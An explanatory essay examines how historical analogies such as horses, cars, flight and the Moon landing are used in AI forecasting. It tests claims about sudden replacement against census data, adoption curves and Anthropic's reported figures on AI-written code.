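# Horses, the Moon landing and faster-than-light travel: historical analogies in AI forecasting

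## What a historical analogy is asked to show about AI

In AI forecasting, a historical analogy is an argument that AI will develop as some earlier technology did, because the two are alike in a relevant respect. Many popular examples come from transport. For thousands of years, a horse was the fastest way to cross land. Then cars and tractors took over the horse's work, the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and people walked on the Moon in 1969. There are still no settlements on Mars or ships on their way to other stars, though someone extrapolating from this progress in 1969 might have expected both by now.

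People who expect AI to astonish its doubters use the early part of the sequence. In Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), Max Roser notes that many people lived to see both the Wrights' first flight, which lasted less than a minute, and the Moon landing 66 years later. He concludes that he will probably see technologies in his lifetime that he cannot now imagine. AI is his main candidate, because intelligence drives innovation.

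The same lives can also be used to argue that technological change has slowed. Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* opens with the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who dined with Orville Wright in 1927 and was invited by Neil Armstrong to the launch of Apollo 11 in 1969. The article uses Lindbergh's life to show how fast technology used to change. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, makes a related point about large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. He writes that a sensible observer in the 1960s could have looked at the rate of progress and expected a Moon base and people on Mars, and would have been wrong. Carlini takes the case for continued exponential growth equally seriously, and says that neither outcome would surprise him.

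Fisher and Severini (2025) claim in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent disputes over whether AI will transform society are mainly about the history of technology and only secondarily about AI. That seems too strong for some of the disputes, since, as they acknowledge, whether computing resources will run short is a technical question. But they are right that people who agree about AI itself can still disagree about what the Moon landing proves.

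### Terms and present forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions differ on how much of that work is required. Suppose someone divides all such work into 1,000 equally valuable kinds of task. "Nearly all" suggests about 950 of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires most economically valuable work across a wide range of domains, so matching people at 600 might be enough. The largest survey it cites asks about machines that outperform people at every task, which means all 1,000.

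An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and is best given as probabilities over dates. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2038 and 80% by 2070 has a median of 2038 and leaves a 20% chance that it arrives later or never.

Forecasts in 2026 of when AGI will arrive range from a few years away to mid-century, which is why people still argue over precedents. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND early in the year, report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large expert survey available to them, from 2023, has a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. Different definitions of AGI explain part of the spread,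 but people with similar training and the same data still reach very different dates.

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor over equal periods, so its doubling time stays the same. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten.

An S-curve, or sigmoid, begins almost exponentially, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest, and then flattens towards a ceiling. Take the standard version, the logistic curve, with the same start, nearly the same early doubling time and a ceiling of 1,000:

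x(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)), with t in years.

After five years this curve is at 31 and the exponential is at 32. Few real measurements are precise enough to distinguish the two. After ten years the values are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768.

Many arguments about AI trends now concern the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system that succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and hardly any two-day tasks has a 90% horizon of ten minutes and a 50% horizon of two hours. The gap can be much larger. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that at the end of 2026, the 50% horizon will be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, while the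 90% horizon for those tasks will be more like hours or days. Neither forecast covers work in general.

### The parts of an analogical argument

Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth, which supports life. They orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses Reid's argument to show the general form of an analogical argument. Such an argument has a source case (the Earth), a target (another planet), one or more shared features (the orbit, the axis) and a projected feature (life), which the arguer knows the source has and infers that the target has too. The two readings of flight have the same parts.

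| Part | Argument that progress will astonish | Argument that progress will stop |
|---|---|---|
| Source case | Flight from 1903 to 1969 | Crewed spaceflight after the first landing |
| Target | AI | AI |
| Shared feature | Fast improvement from a feeble start | Fast improvement that depends on rising spending |
| Projected feature | Results that early witnesses could not imagine | A long halt when the spending falls |

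Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy, because a resemblance can be real and have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too.

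An analogy can hold between things that look different. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are similar. A rocket has almost nothing in common with a language model, but the comparison can still be a good one if progress in both depends in the same way on a sponsor's patience.

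In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse made relevance a condition of a sound analogical argument. She held that the shared features must be causally related to the projected feature in the source case, and that there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. She also required that no known difference between the two cases involve essential features. Reid's argument does poorly by this standard because having a moon was never known to help make a planet habitable.

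Arguments by analogy also differ in how strong a conclusion they are meant to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a conclusion with some degree of probability from one that merely deserves to be taken seriously. Readers of Reid split roughly along this line. Susan Stebbing found his argument "not unplausible" because it claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill apparently rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Roser and Carlini mostly make the modest kind of claim. Roser wants readers to accept that the future may look very different, and Carlini wants them to have wide error bars. A few striking precedents can support that much, but they are not enough on their own to decide between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2050.

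### Five claims that often run together

Writers who cite the history of transport may be defending any of these:

- The trend will continue.
- The trend will flatten.
- The present approach cannot reach the goal.
- Replacement will be sudden once machines reach parity with people.
- The goal is impossible.

Predictions that a trend will continue and that it will flatten conflict only if they concern the same quantity over the same period. According to Fisher and Severini, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that each single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, while a succession of technologies, each building on the last, keeps the overall trend exponential.

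A trend that is certain to flatten may still pass the level people care about before it does. In the logistic example above, if human ability is 300, the exponential reaches it after about 8.2 years and the S-curve after about 8.7, so the plateau delays parity by about six months. If human ability is 1,200, the S-curve never reaches it. A forecast that a trend will flatten is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ceiling.

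Some analogies are used to argue that the present approach to AI cannot reach the goal even if it keeps improving. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares current AI to aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aeroplanes improved enormously over the twentieth century and changed war, trade and travel, but no amount of improvement would have flown one to the Moon. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, the author regrets the word "plateau" because the argument doesn't require progress to stop. The chess program Stockfish keeps getting better, and the 2026 version easily beats the 2024 one, but it is no nearer to doing anything except play chess. On this view, language models may keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more.

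Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even if language models can never be AGI, it does not follow that AGI is too distant to worry about. That common inference also depends on how large a new idea the field needs. Some of the landmarks on the way to current systems came close together: modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design underlying today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. Another step of that size might take a few years, but Brooks's comparison assumes a step as large as the one from propellers to rockets, which might take much longer.

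The horse is the usual analogy for the claim that machines will suddenly replace workers once they can match them. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960, as engines improved until they could replace horses in effectively every productive role. If the parallel holds, it helps predict what will happen to workers after machines match them, but not when machines will do so.

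Impossibility is the strongest of the five claims, and transport history offers the least support for it. Fisher and Severini list the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the questions that divide believers in transformative AI from sceptics. Transport does provide one clear impossibility, since the curve of vehicle speeds that G. Harry Stine extended in 1961 ran past the speed of light, and a law of physics forbids that. But Carlini observes that nobody has produced a comparable law for language models. Critics have instead named limits that they expect the models never to pass, and the models have already passed several.

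### Four questions to put to each case

What a historical trend suggests about AI depends on which quantity is measured. The historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, generalised it into a law of acceleration, and later extended the law to thought itself. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Coal output did have a real doubling time, but he wrongly let it stand for everything else. In spaceflight, the distance people travel from Earth stopped rising while the uses of space kept growing. MIT Technology Review's *What Neil Armstrong got wrong* (2019) judges that reaching the Moon did little to change society, although space technology changed it in other ways. For AI, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares candidate curves by how well each predicts data held back from the fitting,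 and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, so the case for acceleration would look weaker on the fourth alone.

Some historical analogies are meant to show why a trend continued or stopped. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that the best way to predict when growth will end is to understand the process that produces it. His simplest example is an epidemic. Cases rise exponentially at first and level off when few people are left to infect, so a forecaster who knows the rate of spread and the number of susceptible people can estimate in advance when that will happen. Without that knowledge, the forecaster can correctly say that "all exponentials end" but not when, which makes the claim nearly useless.

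Applying Hesse's condition means checking whether AI shares that cause. Congress cut the money for Apollo. AI also depends on large and rising spending, but much of its money comes from investors who hope for a return, and that difference is directly relevant to whether the funding will stop. Hesse's condition may still be a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal rods. His guess was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, and he asked for an experiment to test it. A historical analogy with no known shared cause can likewise be a reason to measure something about AI.

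Brooks is unusually open about having formed his beliefs about AI before looking for an analogy that fitted them. The analogy may still be apt, and it explains his view well, but it adds little independent evidence for that view. The history of flight is especially easy to select from, because it favours optimists if it ends in 1969 and pessimists if it continues for another fifty years. A forecaster can limit this kind of selection by choosing the measure and the period before looking at the outcome, or by calculating a base rate from many past technologies.

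## Horses and engines: steady improvement and sudden replacement

In December 2025, Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, published a short essay called *Horses* on his own website. Its subtitle is "AI progress is steady. Human equivalence is sudden."

1. Engines got about 20% better every decade for two centuries.
2. For the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.
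3. Chess programs gained a steady 50 rating points a year, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer would lose 90% of them ten years later.
4. Spending on AI has also grown steadily, and Claude took over most of Jones's work of answering new colleagues' questions within about six months.
5. So AI will probably overtake people suddenly, and leave them less time than horses had.

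Engines that improve by 20% a decade take 38 years to become twice as good. They become about nine times as good in 120 years, but improve by only 44% in the two decades in which, according to Jones, nearly all the horses disappeared. On his account, engines only had to become as good as horses to replace them, so the replacement didn't require a sudden improvement in 1930.

### How a smooth change in cost produces an abrupt switch

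Suppose a given amount of hauling costs $100 by horse and $300 by engine, and the engine's cost falls by a factor of 1.2 each decade. If every buyer picks the cheaper option, the engine sells nothing for about sixty years and then takes the whole market, even though its cost falls at the same rate throughout.

Real buyers differ. One has long, level roads and another has steep fields, so they don't all switch at the same price. A common way to model this is to let the engine's share of the work be

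share = 1 / (1 + r^k),

where r is the engine's cost divided by the horse's, and k is larger the more alike the buyers are.

| Year | Engine's cost | Share if buyers are identical | Share if buyers are similar (k = 10) | Share if buyers vary widely (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 40 | $145 | 0% | 2% | 19% |
| 50 | $121 | 0% | 13% | 32% |
| 60 | just over $100 | 0% | 49% | 50% |
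| 70 | $84 | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| 80 | $70 | 100% | 97% | 81% |

The engine's share takes 24 years to go from 10% to 90% when buyers are similar and 60 years when they vary widely, although the engine improves at the same rate in both cases. Steady progress can thus produce a sudden switch, but only if the engine reaches parity with the horse for most of the work at about the same time.

The example also holds the horse's cost at $100, but that cost fell. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, found that tractors pushed down the prices of both horses and feed. After inflation, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920, partly because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers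 in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South. Cheap horses delayed southern farmers' switch to tractors.

A horse is worth keeping only while its work brings in at least as much as its upkeep costs. Some economists argue that people will always have useful work because they will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to the machine. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why comparative advantage didn't save the horse. Say a tractor can plough 5 acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles, and a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles. Each acre the tractor ploughs means 10 fewer ton-miles hauled, and each acre the horse ploughs means only 5 fewer, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who owns both should let the horse plough an acre and use the tractor to haul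 10 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles bring in $2 and the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

### What the census shows

The census counts in USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table published with the 1959 agricultural census, don't support the claim that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change since the previous row |
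|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.1 million | |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | +5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −61% |

The fall from 1930 to 1950 was 60%, and a fall of nearly 90% took about four decades, from 1920 to 1959. The series also shows no sudden drop. Farms lost 6.3 million animals in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s. The percentage lost per decade grew mainly because each decade began with fewer animals.

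The decline also started well before 1930. According to *Less Horses* (1944), a newspaper notice, the number of horses on farms had fallen every year since the start of 1915, from 21.4 million to 9.3 million. The number of mules kept increasing until 1925, so the combined count of horses and mules hides the early decline in horses.

Jones's description fits horses off the farm much better. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million such horses in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. Their number fell 89% in fifteen years, mostly in the last five, as motor vehicles replaced them on the streets.

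Even on farms, the shift away from horses was faster than the total number of horses suggests, because a horse can work for well over a decade and the number alive lags behind farmers' decisions about what to buy. By the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power farmers added, although in 1930 they still supplied 60% of all the power on farms. Breeders also reacted quickly. In six major breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the price of a grown horse, relative to the cost of raising one, cut the ratio of foals to horses by about 7% to 9%. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

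If people follow the same pattern, replacement will show up in hiring and training long before total employment, so a forecaster who watched only total employment could miss it for years.

The number of horses also overstates how much work they still did towards the end. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that about two-thirds of the farms still using horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year. Many farmers kept old horses out of sentiment after buying a tractor. This gives Jones's argument some support, because the work disappeared faster than the horses did.

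But lower costs didn't always bring a quick switch. Csorba cites a 1943 study from the South in which tractors cut operating expenses per acre by up to half for some jobs that mules had done. Fifteen years later, the South Atlantic and East South Central states still had 38% of the country's horses and mules. A farmer with a small plot of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor and its implements without also doing paid work for neighbours.

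### Canals and railways increased the demand for horses

Engines created work for horses during much of this 120-year period, so the premise that they made no difference to horses in that time is also wrong. The Victorian Web gives 4.3 million horses and mules in the United States in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910, including those not on farms. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900.

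A horse towing a barge can move about fifty times as much as a horse pulling a cart, so some people in eighteenth-century England expected canals to greatly reduce the need for horses. But cheaper transport led people to send far more goods, and the total demand for horses held steady or grew.

Railways almost immediately destroyed one kind of horse work, pulling coaches. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did by 1833. Passengers and freight still had to get to the station, however, which Henry (2025) notes in explaining why horse numbers rose so much in the railway age. *horse drawn society* (2008) quotes the historian F. M. L. Thompson as saying that without carts and carriages the railways would have been "like stranded whales". It also reports that the London and South Western Railway paid £54 17s for a horse in 1872, up from £44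 10s for the same type five years earlier. Horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The railways themselves owned many horses. According to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016), British railways had 27,826 horses for carting goods and moving wagons at the peak in 1913. They still had 9,077 in 1945 and retired the last one in 1967.

Someone looking at this record in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that better engines were good for horses. Seventy years of evidence supported that conclusion, but it proved wrong within a generation because motor vehicles could handle both short and long trips. Strong employment while AI improves is therefore weak evidence that people will keep their jobs once AI can do nearly everything they do. The railway years are also a problem for Jones's argument, because steam had outperformed horses at long-distance passenger travel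 by the early 1830s. Engines therefore reached "equivalence" in some jobs about a century before they reached it in others.

### The arithmetic of the chess example

Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the score that the player can expect, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

This is the same curve as in the engine-buyer example, with the rating gap replacing the logarithm of the cost ratio. A program rated 382 points below a grandmaster scores 10%, and one rated 382 points above scores 90%. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 763 points, or a little over fifteen years at 50 points a year.

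At that rate, the program would gain 500 points in ten years, which would raise its score from 10% to about 66%. It would need to gain 76 points a year to complete the reversal in that time. Jones also refers to winning 90% of games, which is at least as demanding as scoring 90%, because draws don't count as wins.

So his numbers are inconsistent, but they need only a modest correction. Over forty years of steady gains, the grandmaster would still go from strong favourite to having almost no chance in about fifteen years. A bigger weakness is that a chess program can win without being cheaper than the grandmaster, and without anyone rearranging a farm or an office to use it. Chess shows how quickly relative performance can reverse, but not how quickly employers would act on the change.

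Human chess players did not disappear when computers began to beat them, because spectators want to watch people. Horses similarly remained in demand for recreation, which accounted for almost all of the 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States in 1999. Farms had more of these animals that year than in 1960.

### Anthropic's figures on its own work

A reader of *Horses* objected on the forum Hacker News that AI spending doesn't belong in a list with engine efficiency and chess ratings. The objection is a good one, because efficiency and ratings measure what a machine can do and spending doesn't. A measure of ability, such as the time horizon, would be a closer match.

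Anthropic's reports about its own staff are a more direct test of the suddenness claim. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

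These are a company's figures about its own product, and similar claims have been premature before. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research examined the claim about seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and doubted that it was true even at Anthropic. Still, a rise from a few per cent to over 80% in about fifteen months is much faster than anything that happened on American farms.

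It is less clear that human equivalence caused the switch. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* quotes Anthropic's judgement that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and "roughly at parity" by the time of the report. Claude was therefore already writing most of the code at about the time its quality matched that of human code. That makes sense if speed and cost matter as well as quality, since slightly worse code can be preferable if it arrives in minutes. Forecasts that expect replacement only after AI matches human quality may therefore predict it too late.

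The engineers still had jobs. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026) describes them as directing and reviewing the work rather than typing code, and reports Anthropic's caveat that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review of code had become a bottleneck. Anthropic has also said it has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

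Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, explains how both things can be true. If coding takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose coding is half of the work and becomes eight times faster. The project then goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would no more than double its speed. Faster research depends on automating the other half as well.

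There are signs that this has started. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so they call for more caution than a count of merged code. A rise that large in six months is consistent with the start of a sudden switch, but the share could also level off once Claude leads all the work that is easy to specify and check.

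Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its abilities cross a certain threshold. They use software engineering as their test because it has few regulatory barriers to automation, and they expect most other professions to have more protection. The Anthropic figures support them insofar as engineers kept their jobs after most of the typing was automated. But demand for horses also grew during the railway age, so the absence of mass layoffs so far doesn't show what will happen when AI takes over the reviewing and directing.

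### One threshold or thousands

Farms used horses' pulling power for several jobs, and tractors became able to do them one at a time. Early gasoline tractors could plough and harrow but would have crushed a growing crop. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could drive between the rows and power the implements it towed. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers introduced on new tractors in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

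Until then, many farmers who bought a tractor had to keep their animals. In 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. By 1954, 38% had only a tractor. Because a farmer can't keep part of a horse, a single remaining task can justify keeping the animal for years, and the farmer may give it up soon after that task is gone.

Human jobs contain many more tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of work, and machines take over each one within a year of matching people at it. If the dates when machines match people are spread evenly over twenty years, machines take over about 50 kinds of work a year and the change is gradual, but if nearly all the dates fall within the same two years, it is sudden. Jones's conclusion requires the dates to cluster, and the examples of the engine and the chess program cannot show that they will.

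A canal boat helped with one task, whereas the same language model can write code, answer a new colleague's questions and suggest the next step in an experiment. A general improvement in the model may help with all three, so there is some reason to expect these abilities to arrive in clusters. But they haven't all arrived together. Anthropic tested its models on research sessions in which a person was about to take a wrong turn. BeInCrypto reports that Claude Mythos Preview picked a better next step 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because the person had gone wrong in all of these sessions, a score of 50% doesn't mean parity with researchers in general. Anthropic also says that Claude has not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

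Even a machine that can do every task might push people out slowly. In the discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches an economy that can produce goods in two ways, either with people and equipment together or with machines alone:

output = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r.

L is human labour, K_h is the equipment people use, and K_r is the machines that work alone. A_h is the productivity of people with their equipment, and A_r is the productivity of the machines. As A_r rises, owners put more of their capital into machines and less into equipment for people. If 1 − α is one-third, as is usually assumed, wages fall unless A_h grows at least a third as fast as A_r.

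If A_h grows by 2% a year and A_r by 10%, wages fall by about 2% a year and take about 35 years to halve. If A_r grows by 30%, they fall by about 12% a year and halve in about six years. The outcome depends on whether tools that make people more productive (A_h) can keep up with machines that work without them (A_r). The author guesses that for horses the equivalent of A_h barely changed between 1910 and 1960.

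## Horses and cars: how long replacement takes once the new machine is better

Inventors had built working petrol cars by the 1880s, but horses did not disappear from American roads until about 1930. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) counts four motor vehicles in the United States in 1895, 8,000 in 1900 and almost half a million in 1910. A technology can therefore take more than forty years to spread after it becomes capable.

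People can make errors in either direction when they use the history of horses and cars to forecast both when AI will be able to do most work and when it will replace the workers. They may learn that replacing horses took decades and conclude that AGI is decades away, although that delay began only after cars worked. Or they may see a billion people take up a chatbot and conclude that AGI is close, although people adopt plenty of products that cannot do most of their work. Suppose AI can do nearly all office work in 2030 and employers take fifteen years to hand it over. The right forecast is then 2030 for the capability and 2045 for the replacement.

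In late 1900, Albert Pope, a leading manufacturer of bicycles and cars, predicted that within ten years large American cities would have more cars than they had horses in 1900 (Flink, 2010, *Car Culture*). National totals can't show whether he was right about those cities, but cars did not match the number of horses on the country's roads until 1917. The belief that cars would replace horses was already common by 1903, but predicting when was much harder.

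### A straight line for replacement

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a formula for how a new technology takes over from an old one, and found that it fitted a wide variety of past replacements. If f is the new technology's share, then

ln(f / (1 − f)) = a + bt,

where t is time in years and a and b are constants. For cars and horses, f / (1 − f) is the number of cars per horse. That number grows by the same factor every year, so its logarithm rises in a straight line, while the share follows an S-curve from 0 to 100%. The logarithm is −2.2 at a share of 10%, 0 at 50% and +2.2 at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/b years.

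Two early counts are enough to draw the trend line. The 1910 horse count comes from Olmstead and Rhode, and the other figures are rounded from Nakicenovic.

| | 1905 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 80,000 | 500,000 |
| Horses off the farm | 3.3 million | 3.45 million |
| Vehicles per horse | 0.024 | 0.145 |
| Logarithm of vehicles per horse | −3.72 | −1.93 |

The logarithm rises by 1.79 in five years, so b is 0.358. To reach +2.20 it must rise another 4.13, which takes 11.5 years at that rate. A forecaster in 1910 would therefore have predicted that motor vehicles would pass 50% in 1915 and 90% in late 1921. In 1922 the country had more than ten million motor vehicles, and the number of horses off the farm was between its 1920 level of 2.13 million and its 1925 level of 380,000. Motor vehicles' share was thus between 82% and 96%, so the forecast would have been good.

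The same method does worse with earlier data. If there were also 3.3 million of these horses in 1900, extrapolating from the 1900 and 1905 counts puts motor vehicles at 90% of the total in 1918, several years too early. Motor vehicles made up only about 0.2% of the total in 1900, and Fisher and Pry assumed a steady course only after a new technology had gained a few per cent of the market.

They also assumed that the replacement would be complete, but some replacements stop partway. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, note that nuclear power supplied less than 4% of American electricity in 1971 and 11% by 1980. A logistic curve through 4% and 11% reaches 90% in about 2015. A forecaster could not have told from those two figures that nuclear power's share would rise only to around 20% by 1990 and stay there, after oil became cheaper and plants began to run out of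 room for their waste.

### What sped up cars and slowed down tractors

Nobody had counted horse-drawn vehicles, so Nakicenovic compared registered cars with non-farm horses and mules. This is a rough substitute, since many wagons needed more than one horse. Cars passed 1% of the combined total shortly after 1900 and 50% in 1917. By 1930 there were 23 million cars and 0.3 million non-farm horses and mules. Those dates imply a logistic growth rate, b, of about 0.3 per year, so cars took roughly fifteen years to go from 10% to 90% of the total.

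Cars made up half of newly built vehicles in 1914 and nearly all of them by 1924, about six years before they had taken over the roads. As with farm horses, what people used changed more slowly than what they bought. The same delay followed American emission rules. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet the rules from 1975, but half the cars on the road in 1980 still had none.

Cars spread quickly partly because they could use existing infrastructure. In 1905, when the United States had fewer than 80,000 motor vehicles, 8% of its roads had a hard surface, laid for horses. The surfaced share did not reach half until the 1940s, so cars replaced horses while most roads were still unsurfaced. The oil industry was several decades old and could supply fuel, and people could make long journeys by rail. Whole systems changed much more slowly. Steamships, for example, made up 1% of American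 merchant tonnage in 1819 and passed 90% only by the 1920s.

In the late 1920s many analysts thought Americans had nearly all the cars they would ever want. Nakicenovic argues that they mistook the end of the horse's replacement for the end of growth in the number of cars. By 1983 Americans had 125 million cars. A forecaster who correctly predicted that cars would reach nearly 100% of road vehicles could still have been wrong about their number by a factor of five.

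Tractors spread more slowly. After inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers bought far more of them in the later decades. Many economists have concluded that farmers adopted tractors too slowly, because they lacked credit, for example, or had farms too small to justify buying one. Manuelli and Seshadri tested a simpler explanation with a model in which farmers can freely rent tractors, horses and land, and always choose the most profitable mix. Given the prices, wages and interest rates of 1910 to 1960, the model closely reproduced the spread of the tractor, although it predicted a faster decline in horses after 1940 than actually occurred.

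Wages partly explain how long tractors took to replace horses. Horses needed more labour than tractors for the same work, so a farmer saved more by switching when labour was expensive. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. With wages held at their 1910 level, Manuelli and Seshadri's model gives about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. They also estimate that the average quality of tractors more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. With quality held at its 1910 level, the model gives far too few tractors.

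Horse prices make hardly any difference in this model, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of working it. That conflicts with Olmstead and Rhode's finding that cheap horses delayed the tractor. Manuelli and Seshadri tuned their model to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests it, and they don't explain why tractors improved so gradually. Still, their result makes it harder to separate how good tractors were from how quickly they spread, because some of what looks like slow adoption was farmers sensibly refusing to buy poor tractors.

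Fifteen years is fast by historical standards. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Arnulf Grübler's study of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years, and steam locomotives took 54.

### AI adoption in 2025 and 2026

Surveys taken within a few months of each other give very different figures for AI adoption in the United States. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of these surveys. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) adds a figure that gives large employers more weight.

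| What counts as adoption | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | about 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for their work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers using it daily | November 2025 | 12% |
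| Workers at firms whose executives report using AI | November 2025 | 78% |

Much of the spread comes from firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while firms with at least 250 employ 56% of the workforce and use AI the most. But size cannot explain why one employment-weighted survey gives 32% and another 78%. Allen suggests that executives may know more about AI use at their firms or feel pressure to report it, and that people answering the Census survey may count only substantial use.

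The jump from 10% to 18% in the share of firms using AI came mostly from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". A Fisher-Pry line drawn through both figures would reach 90% of firms in 2027.

The figures after the change give a much later date. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports 24.6% for the survey completed in mid-October 2026. Going from 18% to 24.6% in about 0.8 years gives a b of 0.5. At that rate, half of firms would use AI around the start of 2029 and 90% in 2033, and the rise from 10% to 90% would take about nine years, compared with fifteen for cars. Small errors in the starting share change these dates considerably. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least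 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate between 17% and 20% from December to May. If the true starting share was 17%, the date for 90% becomes mid-2032, and if it was 19%, late 2034.

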